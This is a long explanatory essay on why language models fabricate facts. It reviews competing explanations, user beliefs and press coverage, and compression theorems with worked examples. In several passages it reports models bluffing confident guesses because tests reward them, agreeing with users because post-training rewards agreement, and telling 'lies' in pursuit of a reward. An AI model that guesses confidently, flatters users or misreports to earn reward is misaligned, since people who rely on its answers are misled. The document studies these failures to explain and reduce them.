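# Why language models make things up: how competing explanations shaped the fixes

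## What counts as a fabrication, and how can an explanation steer the fix?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next. It writes by making that prediction over and over. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. Their answers are nearly always fluent, but some of what they state is false. They may cite a book nobody wrote, give a birthday that is off by months, or describe a court case that never took place. The usual word for this is "hallucination". "Fabrication" is a narrower and more useful word, meaning a plausible, specific and false statement that a language model produces.

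People disagree about why language models make things up. Some say the model keeps only a blurred copy of its training text. Others blame randomness in word choice, gaps in the model's knowledge, its basic design, the later stages of training, or the tests developers use to compare models. The disagreement matters because each explanation implies a different fix.

### Which errors count

In early language research, "hallucination" referred fairly narrowly to text in a summary that the source document did not support. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, describe how later authors stretched the word to cover false claims about the world, ignored instructions and faulty logic. They audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error.

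Departing from a supplied document is a separate problem from fabrication. If a user pastes in a contract with a 30-day payment term and the model's summary gives 60 days, the correct term was in the model's input, and anyone can find the mistake by comparing the two texts. A departure can also be true, as when a model adds a correct fact that the document lacks.

Reasoning errors start from correct information and go wrong along the way, as when a model gets a sum wrong. Researchers differ on whether to call these errors hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, classify miscounting the letters in a word as a hallucination and trace the mistake to models processing text in chunks rather than letters. Under the narrower definition, this is a reasoning error, and there is no obvious reason a fix for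 invented facts would correct it.

A model that names last year's prime minister is repeating something that was true when it was written, so its answer is outdated rather than fabricated. But a question about something more recent than the training text can also lead to fabrication, if the model invents a new fact instead of repeating the old one.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A model that abstains asserts nothing false, but many benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models) mark the abstention wrong. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own paper had done so. Published "hallucination rates" therefore often mix errors with different causes, and a fix may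 lower the total without reducing fabrication.

### How an answer comes about

Most of the explanations place the trouble at one particular step between the training text and the finished answer.

Pretraining comes first. Developers feed the model text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually follows. (The real units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each one conditional on everything before it:

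p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Training reduces the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to what the text contained. This penalty grows as p falls, so it measures how well the model fits the text, and it has no separate term for truth.

One by-product is calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 70 percent of those days. A calibrated model can still be wrong often. If a model has no information about a person's birthday and assigns equal probability to 365 dates, it is perfectly calibrated, but if it has to give a date, that date will almost certainly be wrong.

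Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers, human preferences between answers, and automatic rewards, such as a reward for solving a mathematics problem correctly. This stage shapes the model's tone and helpfulness, as well as how readily it abstains from answering.

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a procedure called decoding picks one. The main setting is temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. If three words have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the first word's share rises to about 66 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 42 percent at 2. At zero, the software always picks the first word. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the likeliest word more likely to be picked,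 whether or not it is true.

Some assistants add retrieval. Before the model writes, software searches the web or a document collection and adds what it finds to the prompt, so the model can answer from the documents.

Benchmarks influence every stage of this sequence without being part of it. As Kalai and colleagues point out, developers use scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms, so a scoring rule can shape a model even if the rule is never used to train it.

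### One question, three wrong answers

On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what PGGB stands for. GPT-5, in ChatGPT, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek, in DeepThink mode, answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them searched the web, abstained or asked for context.

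The letters stand for PanGenome Graph Builder, software for comparing many genomes at once. *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) describes it. All three answers are plausible, specific and false, which makes them fabrications in the full sense. The initials of Claude's answer contain no B, so a reader could have caught the error without knowing any genetics. ChatGPT did say that the meaning depends on context, but that is a comment about acronyms and doesn't indicate that the model might be guessing.

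Each suspected cause suggests its own repair for this one error.

| Suspected cause | Where it acts | Fix that follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lossy memory | Pretraining | Enlarge the model, or repeat the name more often in the training text, so that it survives compression. |
| Random word choice | Decoding | Lower the temperature, so that the likeliest expansion always wins. |
| Missing knowledge | The training text | Add the genetics papers, or fetch them by retrieval when the question arrives. |
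| Faulty design | The architecture, before any training | Build another kind of system, perhaps one that looks names up in a database. |
| Post-training | Post-training | Change the example answers and rewards so that "I don't know" beats a confident invention. |
| Test scoring | The choice between candidate models | Change the benchmarks so that a wrong answer costs more than an abstention. |

The example doesn't show which row applies. *A pangenome graph reference of 30 chicken genomes* spelled out the full name in November 2023, two years before the test. But the makers of the three models do not publish their training data, so it is unknown whether that text, or any like it, was included. The variety of the answers isn't evidence of chance either, since three different models would probably invent three different things even at temperature zero. Testing for chance would require asking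 the same model the question many times.

Kim and colleagues propose roughly that test. They reword a question up to 30 ways without adding any hint ("What is PGGB in genomics?" would not qualify, because it gives part of the answer away), vary the instructions, and try five decoding settings. If any version produces the right answer, the knowledge was accessible and the model failed to use it. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the knowledge is probably absent or inaccessible. The labels stabilize after about ten rewordings. They also help predict whether a repair will work. Across the 14 existing methods that Kim and colleagues re-evaluated, repairs worked far better on errors where the knowledge was accessible.

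A single correct answer is weak proof of knowledge, because a model that guesses will eventually be right on a question with few possible answers. This is a problem for yes-or-no questions, but much less so for an invented acronym. Kim and colleagues report that the typical "accessible" question got a right answer on only 17 percent of rewordings with one model and 13 percent with another.

Some papers in the same audit accepted an explanation without enough evidence. Of the 91 papers, 15 percent concluded that models need outside knowledge, and 11 percent did so without testing whether a change of wording, instruction or decoding would have been enough.

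### From a cause to a course of action

Public policy researchers have studied how blame for a problem leads to a remedy. In 1989 the political scientist Deborah Stone sorted the stories people tell about public problems by the kind of cause they name, and Conis and Hoenicke (2021), in *Measles, Media and Memory*, applied this typology to half a century of newspaper coverage. An accidental cause is fate or bad luck, with nobody at fault. An intentional cause is a person or group that knowingly did harm; the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives the example of companies that put profit before pollution control. An inadvertent cause is a deliberate act with unforeseen consequences, and a mechanical cause is a device or routine doing what somebody set it up to do.

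The choice among these explanations also affects who is expected to act. If fabrication is an accident of statistics, users must learn to live with it, but if companies knowingly ship unreliable products, courts and regulators have a part to play. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom did the research at OpenAI, give an inadvertent explanation, in which tests reward guessing although nobody meant them to. That leaves much of the work to the people who design tests. This doesn't make the explanation false, but causal stories can also be used to persuade, and another chapter of the textbook, *Establishing Causality*, openly recommends them for winning policymakers over to a particular solution.

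In one case from public health, the explanation for a problem only partly matched the remedy. Conis and Hoenicke read 309 articles on measles from two Californian newspapers and found that the blame for the disease's spread moved from nature to government and then to individuals, above all parents who believed misinformation. While the stories increasingly blamed individuals, the federal government expanded its role in overseeing and providing vaccines, and states gave local authorities more power to require them. Requiring vaccines is arguably what one would expect once parents are blamed, but one could not have predicted the larger federal role from the coverage.

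Inside an organisation, the link can be closer and harder to see. *Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993) introduced the idea of a technological frame, meaning the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that a group uses to understand a technology. The study drew on 91 interviews and examined a consulting firm with more than 10,000 employees that installed Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and discussions, in 1991. The firm's technologists thought the program was revolutionary and so intuitive that people would work out its uses for themselves, so they spent little on training. The consultants, who had heard almost nothing about it, took it for something they already knew ("It's big email", said one) and mostly used it for email.

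Here one can trace a belief to a budget and then to a disappointing result, but there were other causes too. The technologists had limited staff, time and money, and might have cut training whatever they believed. The consultants were also short of time; one manager had worked 600 hours of overtime that year. Belief and circumstance favored the same decision, which is the usual difficulty with claims that an idea caused a decision. Campbell (2002), reviewing research on ideas and policy, complained that such studies often fail to identify the mechanism that connects the two.

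### Three checks

Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, sets out ways to do better. The central distinction is between an idea that shaped a decision and an idea that somebody picked up afterwards to justify it. Carried over to fabrication, the advice comes down to three checks on whether an explanation steered a fix:

1. The makers of the fix cite the explanation.
2. The explanation came first.
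3. A rival explanation would have led to a different fix.

The first is the easiest to satisfy and the easiest to fake. Jacobs observes that decision-makers have reasons to present self-interested choices as good policy, and that people also adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done, so even a sincere recollection can mislead. Private records are better evidence than public ones, but the record for commercial AI consists mostly of public papers, product announcements and guidelines.

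The third check matters most. Jacobs gives the example of the British state pension of 1925, which paid pensioners out of current taxes instead of building up a fund. Ministers could have chosen this because it was popular with voters, or because many officials believed that politicians would raid any fund they were given. The order of events points to the second motive. Elected ministers, who had the most to gain from pleasing voters, first proposed a fund, and a committee of civil servants then rejected it because they thought politicians could not be trusted with the money. Some fixes for fabrication are likewise better evidence than others of what the people who adopt them believe. Lowering the temperature makes sense mainly to someone who blames random word choice. Retrieval makes sense whether a company blames lossy memory or missing knowledge, so adopting it does not show which explanation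 the company believes.

Jacobs uses timing only to rule explanations out. An explanation that appeared only after the decision cannot have shaped it, but one that appeared earlier may still be a convenient pick from the many in circulation. All six explanations in the table are now available, so almost any new fix will have a matching explanation that came before it. A fix can also be older than the explanation. In the political scientist John Kingdon's account of policymaking, which *An integrated framework to guide evidence-informed public health policymaking* summarises, problems and solutions develop separately until somebody finds an opportunity to join them, and a solution may exist for years before then. For example, Kalai and colleagues recommend penalties for wrong answers as a remedy for guessing by language models, but credit the approach to work going back to 1970, decades before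 large language models existed. The date to compare with the explanation is therefore when somebody adopted the fix for this purpose, which can be decades after its invention.

An explanation that passes all three checks probably influenced the fix, but it may still be wrong. Engineers can act on a wrong theory, and their fix may even work for reasons they didn't suspect.

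## What do users, journalists and researchers say is the cause?

Users, like engineers, act on theories of why chatbots make things up. They decide whether to trust an answer, check it or reword the question based partly on what they imagine the chatbot is doing. Social scientists call these informal explanations folk theories.

### What users think is happening

Many people think an AI system looks up its answers. In a Searchlight Institute survey of Americans, discussed in *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026), 45 percent thought that an AI system responds to a question by looking up the exact answer in a database, and another 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28 percent chose the correct description, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. The database answer is partly right for assistants with retrieval, which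 consult documents. But someone who pictures a database will probably expect the system to give no answer when an entry is missing, and will probably assume that a detailed answer is genuine.

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study where such ideas come from. Participants formed theories about chatbots by interpreting terms like "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. These theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what it is like and what to expect from it, and they shaped how participants used it. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees in the United States and India had no clear words for how a chatbot produces language, so they talked about "thinking" and "reading". Those words make a false answer look like a lapse, although the same process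 produces both true and false answers.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students in Abu Dhabi what causes hallucination. Of the 52 who offered an explanation, nine said they weren't sure of it. Most blamed the way models generate text. Over 40 percent of the comments in that group mentioned statistical prediction of the next word. Others pointed out that a model has no means of verifying what it writes, or that it has to produce something whether or not it knows the answer. One student wrote, "I've never seen GPT tell me that they don't have an answer". Twenty comments blamed the training data, half citing gaps and the rest errors or bias. A few students blamed vague prompts or a bug in the code. No theme in the analysis corresponds to lossy memory or test scoring.

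Even in this group, some students thought the model searches an internal database and invents something when it finds nothing. Shoufan and Esmaeil call this a misconception, and worry that it leads people to expect that complete training data would end the problem. The model doesn't perform such a search, but many researchers share the underlying suspicion that models make things up where their training text has gaps.

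The participants were well informed, but they may have seemed to know more than they did, because they answered under their own names on a course website and were free to look things up or ask a chatbot. One explanation began "upon doing some research". The general public probably understands less.

### What users do about it

The same students also described how they spot false answers. In 46 percent of the comments, they verified the answer, and in the rest they judged it by whether it seemed wrong. Of the comments about verification, 70 percent described checking outside sources and 30 percent described going back to the model, either to repeat the question or to ask for its source or confidence. One student reasoned that if the answer changes each time, the model is probably guessing. Shoufan and Esmaeil analysed beliefs about causes separately from detection methods, so their results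 don't show whether students who believed the model uses a database checked less.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) used a German-language survey to ask 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. One participant explained not checking its answers with "I trust that the information was taken from valid Google sources". For this participant, the lookup theory was a reason to trust the answers without checking. Only 3 percent of participants explained why they didn't check, so this is an example and not a measured effect.

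In a survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38 percent of participants said they always verify what the chatbot tells them, 51 percent said they do so selectively, and 11 percent said they never do. The 38 percent looks too high, because some participants who claimed to check everything also admitted relying on ChatGPT's summaries uncritically, and the researchers cite an industry survey in which only 27 percent of German users verified AI-generated content. Forty-nine percent said encountering false answers had not changed their trust, while 31 percent reported a significant loss. Some of that loss happened during the survey, when participants saw an example of a hallucination.

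When asked for remedies, a fifth of the participants wanted chatbots to cite their sources, 18 percent wanted training or rules for users, and 16 percent wanted warnings. Several asked for a confidence score. It is hard to tell from these requests what people thought had gone wrong, because cited sources are useful to readers whichever of the six explanations is correct.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States and interviewed 12 of them for *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024). "Banal deception" means that a machine misleads people without any intent to do so. After such an experience, 54.1 percent carried on using ChatGPT as before, 38.6 percent cut back and 7.3 percent stopped. These numbers are hard to apply to fabrication because it was only one of five categories of complaint, and the most common were oversimplified answers (54 percent)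 and outdated ones (42 percent). The study also excluded anyone who had stopped using ChatGPT more than six months earlier.

Zhan and colleagues also asked who was responsible. Half the participants named the designers, 21 percent named ChatGPT itself and 10 percent named users. The answers varied with education and with how often people had received deceptive responses. Responsibility differs from cause, since a person can hold a company responsible for releasing a product without knowing why it fails.

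People may be less likely to suggest a technical cause when a chatbot invents an answer than when it makes another kind of error. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, some participants attributed factual errors to missing knowledge (11 percent) and biased answers to programming (12 percent) or training data (9 percent). The published table has no figure for any of these causes under hallucinations. In 20 percent of the responses about hallucinations, participants accepted that AI makes mistakes. In 15 percent they expected to use it differently, and in 4 percent they blamed the user.

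### What the press tells them

Some of what users believe comes from news coverage, which can give two different explanations within two sentences. ScheerPost's *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (2026) describes hallucinations as "built into these systems", and then cites the journal *Science* for the idea that models "bluff". If the fault is built in, fixing it requires a different kind of system. The idea of bluffing suggests an easier fix, since people bluff less when they are no longer rewarded for it.

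CounterPunch's *When Algorithms Break the News* (2025) goes further, arguing that developers cannot stop hallucinations because they do not fully know the cause. This doesn't follow, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The article also repeats Amr Awadallah's prediction that models "will always hallucinate". Awadallah heads Vectara, which builds AI tools for businesses and publishes a hallucination detector. He may well be right, but Vectara benefits if customers agree with him.

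These two articles come from outlets critical of the industry, so they don't establish what the press as a whole says. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examines a related question, whether journalists describe language models as if they had minds, using 18,032 articles published by 15 English-language outlets between 2022 and 2024. It found that they do, but that this framing is neither dominant nor uniform, and varies more by outlet than by region. How often journalists blame each suspected cause remains unmeasured.

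### The dispute over the name

Academics have put much effort into naming the problem, partly because they expect the name to influence what people do about it. "Hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means perceiving something that isn't there. Šekrst (2026) recounts in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that the term appeared in computer vision before anyone applied it to chatbots. Taken literally, the metaphor describes a system that has lost touch with the world, so the natural fix is to connect it to real documents.

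Few researchers take the word "hallucination" literally, and they don't agree on what else it means. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, review two attempts to find a shared definition. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta searched fourteen databases for definitions, and Venkit and colleagues read 103 publications and surveyed 171 practitioners; neither team found consistent usage. Some of the definitions collected in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) include a diagnosis, so an author who starts from one of them has assumed a cause before looking at any evidence. In one, hallucinations emerge when models favor novelty over usefulness. In another, they come from errors in encoding and decoding, and in a third, from the system's inability to interpret data.

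"Confabulation" is the main medical alternative. In patients, it means filling a gap in memory with something false, without intending to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a more precise metaphor would improve understanding and might suggest new directions for the field. The US standards agency NIST has since adopted the word. The term implies that the remedy is to find and fill the gaps, or to get the model to flag them. But *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* points out that although patients and models both fill gaps with something coherent, they do so by entirely different mechanisms. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a treatment that helps patients to work on software.

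The word "hallucination" has been most useful where researchers gave it a technical meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar and colleagues restrict it to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked the same question about what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They distinguish these claims from errors a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, "lies" told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

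The definition leads to a test. Software asks the question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how far they scatter. In the simplest version the measure is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers all agree, H is zero. If five say G12C and five say G12D, H is log 2, or about 0.69, and the software flags the answer as unreliable. This is more or less the method of the student in Abu Dhabi who repeated the question to see whether the answer changed. It has a blind spot that Müller and colleagues point out: a model that gives the same wrong answer every time looks perfectly reliable.

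Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, would drop both medical terms. Their 2024 article *ChatGPT is bullshit* borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who cares what the truth is and tries to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care. Developers design language models to produce convincing text, so Hicks and colleagues argue that the output is at least "soft" bullshit, meaning text produced without concern for truth and without any intent to mislead people about that lack of concern. The article had more than 400,000 reads by the time Times Higher Education covered it.

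Much of Hicks and colleagues' case concerns remedies. They argue that people who believe a model hallucinates will try to connect it to real sources, and that such attempts have failed because the model merely uses the sources to make its text more convincing. This claim that a metaphor steered a fix doesn't do well on the three checks. Hicks and colleagues raise the connection as a worry, without naming a developer who chose retrieval because of the word "hallucinate". Retrieval also fits rival explanations that don't draw on psychiatry. And "failed" is too strong, because Müller and colleagues conclude from the research that retrieval measurably reduces hallucination, though it doesn't eliminate it.

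Several philosophers have replied. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) finds that earlier responses by Fisher, by Tigard, and by Gunkel and Coghlan either miss the argument or answer only part of it. Routledge's fuller rebuttal is that applying Frankfurt's idea to ChatGPT has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Routledge also objects that in education the label undermines efforts to reduce harm and conflicts with what teachers now regard as good practice. A shorter public version, *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, calls for memorable concepts aimed at particular kinds of bad output. That seems right, at least for fabrication, because a model's true statements are also bullshit in the Glasgow sense, so developers can't use the word to pick out the false ones.

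Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues coined the term "stochastic parrot" in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, for a system that strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. Some of the students in Abu Dhabi held a similar view, that language models "don't really understand what they're saying". Bender and her colleagues recommended curating and documenting training data and putting research effort into something other than ever larger models. These remedies make sense given that they were criticizing the race to build larger models rather than false answers in particular.

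The parrot and bullshit explanations both face the objection that models can have usable information about their own reliability. Müller and colleagues cite 2022 work by Kadavath and others, who found that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. Developers can use this information even if the model understands nothing, but describing models as completely indifferent to truth would discourage developers from looking for it. The information is of little help to users unless it shows up in the answer.

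All these authors assume that the name matters, but no experiment appears to have tested this, so the claim that "hallucination" misleads the public is for now a reasonable guess. Researchers could easily test it by showing people the same false answer, describing it at random as a hallucination, a confabulation, bullshit or an error, and asking whom they blame and whether they would use the system again. *Who's Sorry Now* comes closest to such a test, but it compares kinds of error and kinds of apology, not names for the same error.

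The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG. Unlike the other metaphors, this one suggests a mechanism that researchers can test, the loss of detail in compression.

### How researchers sort the causes

Technical surveys mostly avoid the metaphors and divide causes by stage. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort them into data, training and inference (the stage at which the model writes its answer), and match each with its own repairs, such as better data where it is biased or incomplete and changes to decoding where word choice is unstable. This helps engineers decide where to intervene, but it is less useful for diagnosing a particular error. When GPT-3 invents medical prescriptions from incomplete clinical prompts, for example, Lamba and colleagues say that gaps in the data, mismatched training or the inference process could each be the cause.

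Lamba and colleagues compared their survey with ten earlier ones. By their coding, nine of the ten cover ways to reduce hallucination but only five cover causes, so four describe fixes without explaining the problem. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the coding is strict, crediting none of the ten with covering detection. The survey's selection of literature also deserves caution. Lamba and colleagues started with 157 articles and kept 30, and they discarded 58 because they could not get the full text.

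In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025), writing from communication research, compares three causes to slices of Swiss cheese. They are flawed training data, an opaque training process and weak checking of the output, and a falsehood reaches the public where the holes line up. In one of Shao's examples, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. A person had invented the story, so strictly speaking the system did not fabricate it. Shao adds that vague or conflicting prompts from users make false answers more likely, and so recommends measures for individuals, groups and institutions. Several things probably do go wrong at once, but this account is broad enough to support nearly any remedy and gives no reason to try one before another.

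Müller and colleagues more usefully divide the explanations into three accounts, which differ in what they imply mitigation can achieve. In the statistical-objective account, which follows Kalai and colleagues, hallucination results from training and scoring, so better scoring should fix part of the problem. The computability account rests on a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. If this account is right, developers cannot eliminate errors and should aim to manage and disclose them. In the alignment account, the cause is post-training, in which human raters reward answers that agree with them. If so, a model that apologizes and changes its answer may only be agreeing with the user, so asking it to reconsider is a poor way to correct errors.

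Müller and colleagues call the accounts complementary, and a developer could consistently accept all of them. A proof that some errors must remain does not establish how many there will be, or whether they will occur on questions anyone asks, so it gives no reason to leave the scoring or the post-training unchanged. For a long time, researchers lacked evidence for choosing among causes. Šekrst quotes the observation, from a 2021 paper on machine translation, that nobody had empirically validated a coherent theory of hallucination, though engineers were already building repairs by then.

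## Do models make things up because their memory is compressed?

According to the lossy-memory explanation, a language model makes things up when it fills in details that its compressed copy of the training text has lost. Ted Chiang's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), published in the New Yorker, made this idea famous with a story about a photocopier.

### The photocopier and the JPEG

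In 2013, workers at a German construction company noticed that their Xerox machine was changing their floor plans. The original plan gave three rooms areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. To compress each scanned page, the machine stored a single image for all regions that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as the same. Because the wrong numbers were printed crisply, readers had less reason to suspect an error than if they had been smudged. Xerox released a patch in 2014.

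The copier used lossy compression, which permanently discards information, as JPEG files do with photographs. Chiang asks readers to imagine saving the entire web on a server with one percent of the necessary space. The software would have to store statistical patterns instead of exact words, and would answer questions with the gist. On this view, ChatGPT's false answers are compression artifacts that, like the room labels, look fine until somebody compares them with the original. The one percent is part of the thought experiment, not a measurement of any model.

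Chiang also proposed a test. A JPEG gets worse each time someone resaves it, so if a chatbot's text is a degraded copy of the web, the chatbot's maker should refuse to train the next model on it. Chiang predicted that OpenAI would try to keep such text out of GPT-4's training data. If models ever produced text as good as their training text, the analogy would no longer apply.

OpenAI never published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't check the prediction. The broader test has gone against the analogy. Within months of the essay, Microsoft was training its small Phi models partly on textbooks written by GPT-3.5, and in 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller existing models on output from its R1 model. Chiang was right about careless copying, since Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output deteriorate. Developers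 avoid much of this by checking the text first, for example by keeping only the solutions that reach the right answer, which adds information in a way that resaving a JPEG does not.

But the test is a poor one for fabrication. A model can learn to reason from another model's worked solutions and still garble birthdays.

A week after the essay, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow offered a different comparison in Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). A JPEG tries to recreate one particular picture. There are many good ways to write an encyclopedia article, though, and a model only has to produce one of them. Fortnow therefore compared training to making orange juice concentrate: it takes the randomness out of human writing, as a factory takes out the water, and the model later adds fresh randomness. Formally, the model stores a short program p that describes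 a set of m possible texts, of which the real text x is a typical member:

|p| + log₂ m ≈ K(x)

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces x exactly, and log₂ m is the number of bits needed to pick x out of the set.

Fortnow was writing about prose, but the comparison also explains fabrication rather well. Any wording in the set will do, but only one of 365 dates is a person's birthday. Specifying that date takes about 8.5 bits, and if compression discarded those bits, adding new ones produces a different date that looks just as plausible.

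### A limit on what a small memory can recall

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, turned lossy memory into a theorem. Suppose there are N questions, each with one of K possible answers assigned at random, so that no rule helps. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions and has B bits in which to store them. It must then answer a question drawn at random from all N, without looking anything up or abstaining. Its error rate E obeys

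E ≥ (M/N)·δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K)

The second half is the part of the error due to missing knowledge, which comes from questions absent from the learner's training data. These questions make up a share 1 − M/N of the total, and a guess among K answers is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K.

The first half is the cost of compression. M/N is the share of questions whose answers the learner saw, and B/M is the number of bits available for each. The function δ* gives the lowest error rate that anyone can achieve with that many bits per fact. It comes from Claude Shannon's work on lossy compression, in which tolerating an error rate of D requires

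R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

bits per fact, where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). Perfect recall costs log₂ K bits. The two subtractions are what a learner saves by tolerating errors, since it needn't record which answers are wrong (h) or what they should have been (the last term). δ*(r) is the smallest D for which R(D) is no more than r.

Take 1,000 questions with ten possible answers each, a learner that has seen 500 of the answers, and one bit of memory per fact. Perfect recall would need log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits per fact. Solving R(D) = 1 gives an error rate of about 0.42 on the facts the learner has seen, so

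E ≥ 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

With unlimited memory, the bound would be 0.45. Compression accounts for the other 21 points, all on facts that were in the training data.

A learner with 500 bits to store the answers to 500 facts makes the fewest errors by spreading the loss across all of them. The best code gets 42 percent of the answers wrong, compared with 63 percent if the learner memorizes about 150 perfectly and guesses the rest. But a learner with 150 perfect answers could record which ones they were and abstain on the others, whereas under the best code all 500 answers are equally doubtful.

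Adding data can raise the error on observed facts even as the total error falls. In one of Wang and colleagues' calculations, with 5,000 questions and 160 bits, increasing the number of observed facts from 50 to 2,000 raises the error on observed facts from 1 to 79 percent. The error over all questions falls slightly, from 89 to 86 percent, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would keep adding facts.

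The theorem is about random facts, but real knowledge is full of patterns. Wang and colleagues also make the learner's task easier by counting only the memory needed to store the answers, not the memory needed to record which question each answer belongs to.

### Adding facts until the model loses them

To see whether real models behave this way, Wang and colleagues made up names, assigned each a random digit from 0 to 9, and trained existing models on two sentences about each pair. They left the original model alone and trained only an adapter, a small set of additional weights whose size they could vary. These are the error rates for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on facts it had been trained on:

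| Facts added | Small adapter | Medium adapter | Large adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Guessing would give 90 percent. The models always gave their most likely answer, so random word choice can't explain these errors. Missing knowledge can't explain them either, because the facts were in the training text.

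One of the models DeepSeek had trained on R1's output did no better. With a medium adapter, its error rose from 3.5 percent at 512 facts to 85 percent at 28,672, so a model can pass Chiang's test and still have a lossy memory. It also did worse when Wang and colleagues reworded the questions. At 8,192 facts, it missed 33 percent of direct questions, 57 percent of paraphrases and 63 percent of questions that described the relation differently. A model can therefore store a fact but fail to retrieve it for most wordings, which is what Kim and colleagues' rewording test detects.

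When the answers had structure, with each underlying fact determining the answers to ten questions, the error on 8,192 questions fell from 45 to 9 percent. Chiang similarly argues that a file containing a million sums compresses best into a calculator program.

### Why a blurred memory can look confident

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) offers a reason why a model with a blurred memory might not simply report low confidence. Guo and Li consider a vast collection of plausible statements, of which only a tiny share are true. The model has seen every true statement during training, with no errors in the data, and should treat all other statements as false. It gives each statement a score x between 0 and 1. The penalty is −ln x if the statement is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. Guo and Li ask which scores keep the penalties lowest for a given amount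 of memory.

One might expect the best scores to be high for facts the model remembers well and middling for the rest. In fact, the unique best solution gives every true statement the same high score. Most false statements get zero, but a fraction q of them get exactly the score of the true ones. The memory needed is

bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

Ten bits per fact bring q down to about one in 1,000, and each further bit halves it. But there are usually far more false statements than true ones. If 10,000 of the ten trillion possible 13-digit numbers are genuine, one in 1,000 means about a million accepted fakes for every genuine number. (This isn't a fabrication rate, because a model doesn't pick among them evenly.)

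The same effect occurs in Bloom filters, which are compact structures for testing whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter stores only a trace of each member, so it never misses a member but occasionally accepts an item outside the set that has a matching trace.

Kalai and colleagues want models to abstain when their chance of being right falls below a stated level. But if some false statements have the same confidence score as true ones, any threshold that rejects the false statements also rejects those true ones.

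Giving up some facts can still help if it happens during training. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derive a limit on the share β of false statements that a model accepts if it recalls a share α of the facts. With R bits per fact, it is

β ≥ 2^(−(R + h(α))/α)

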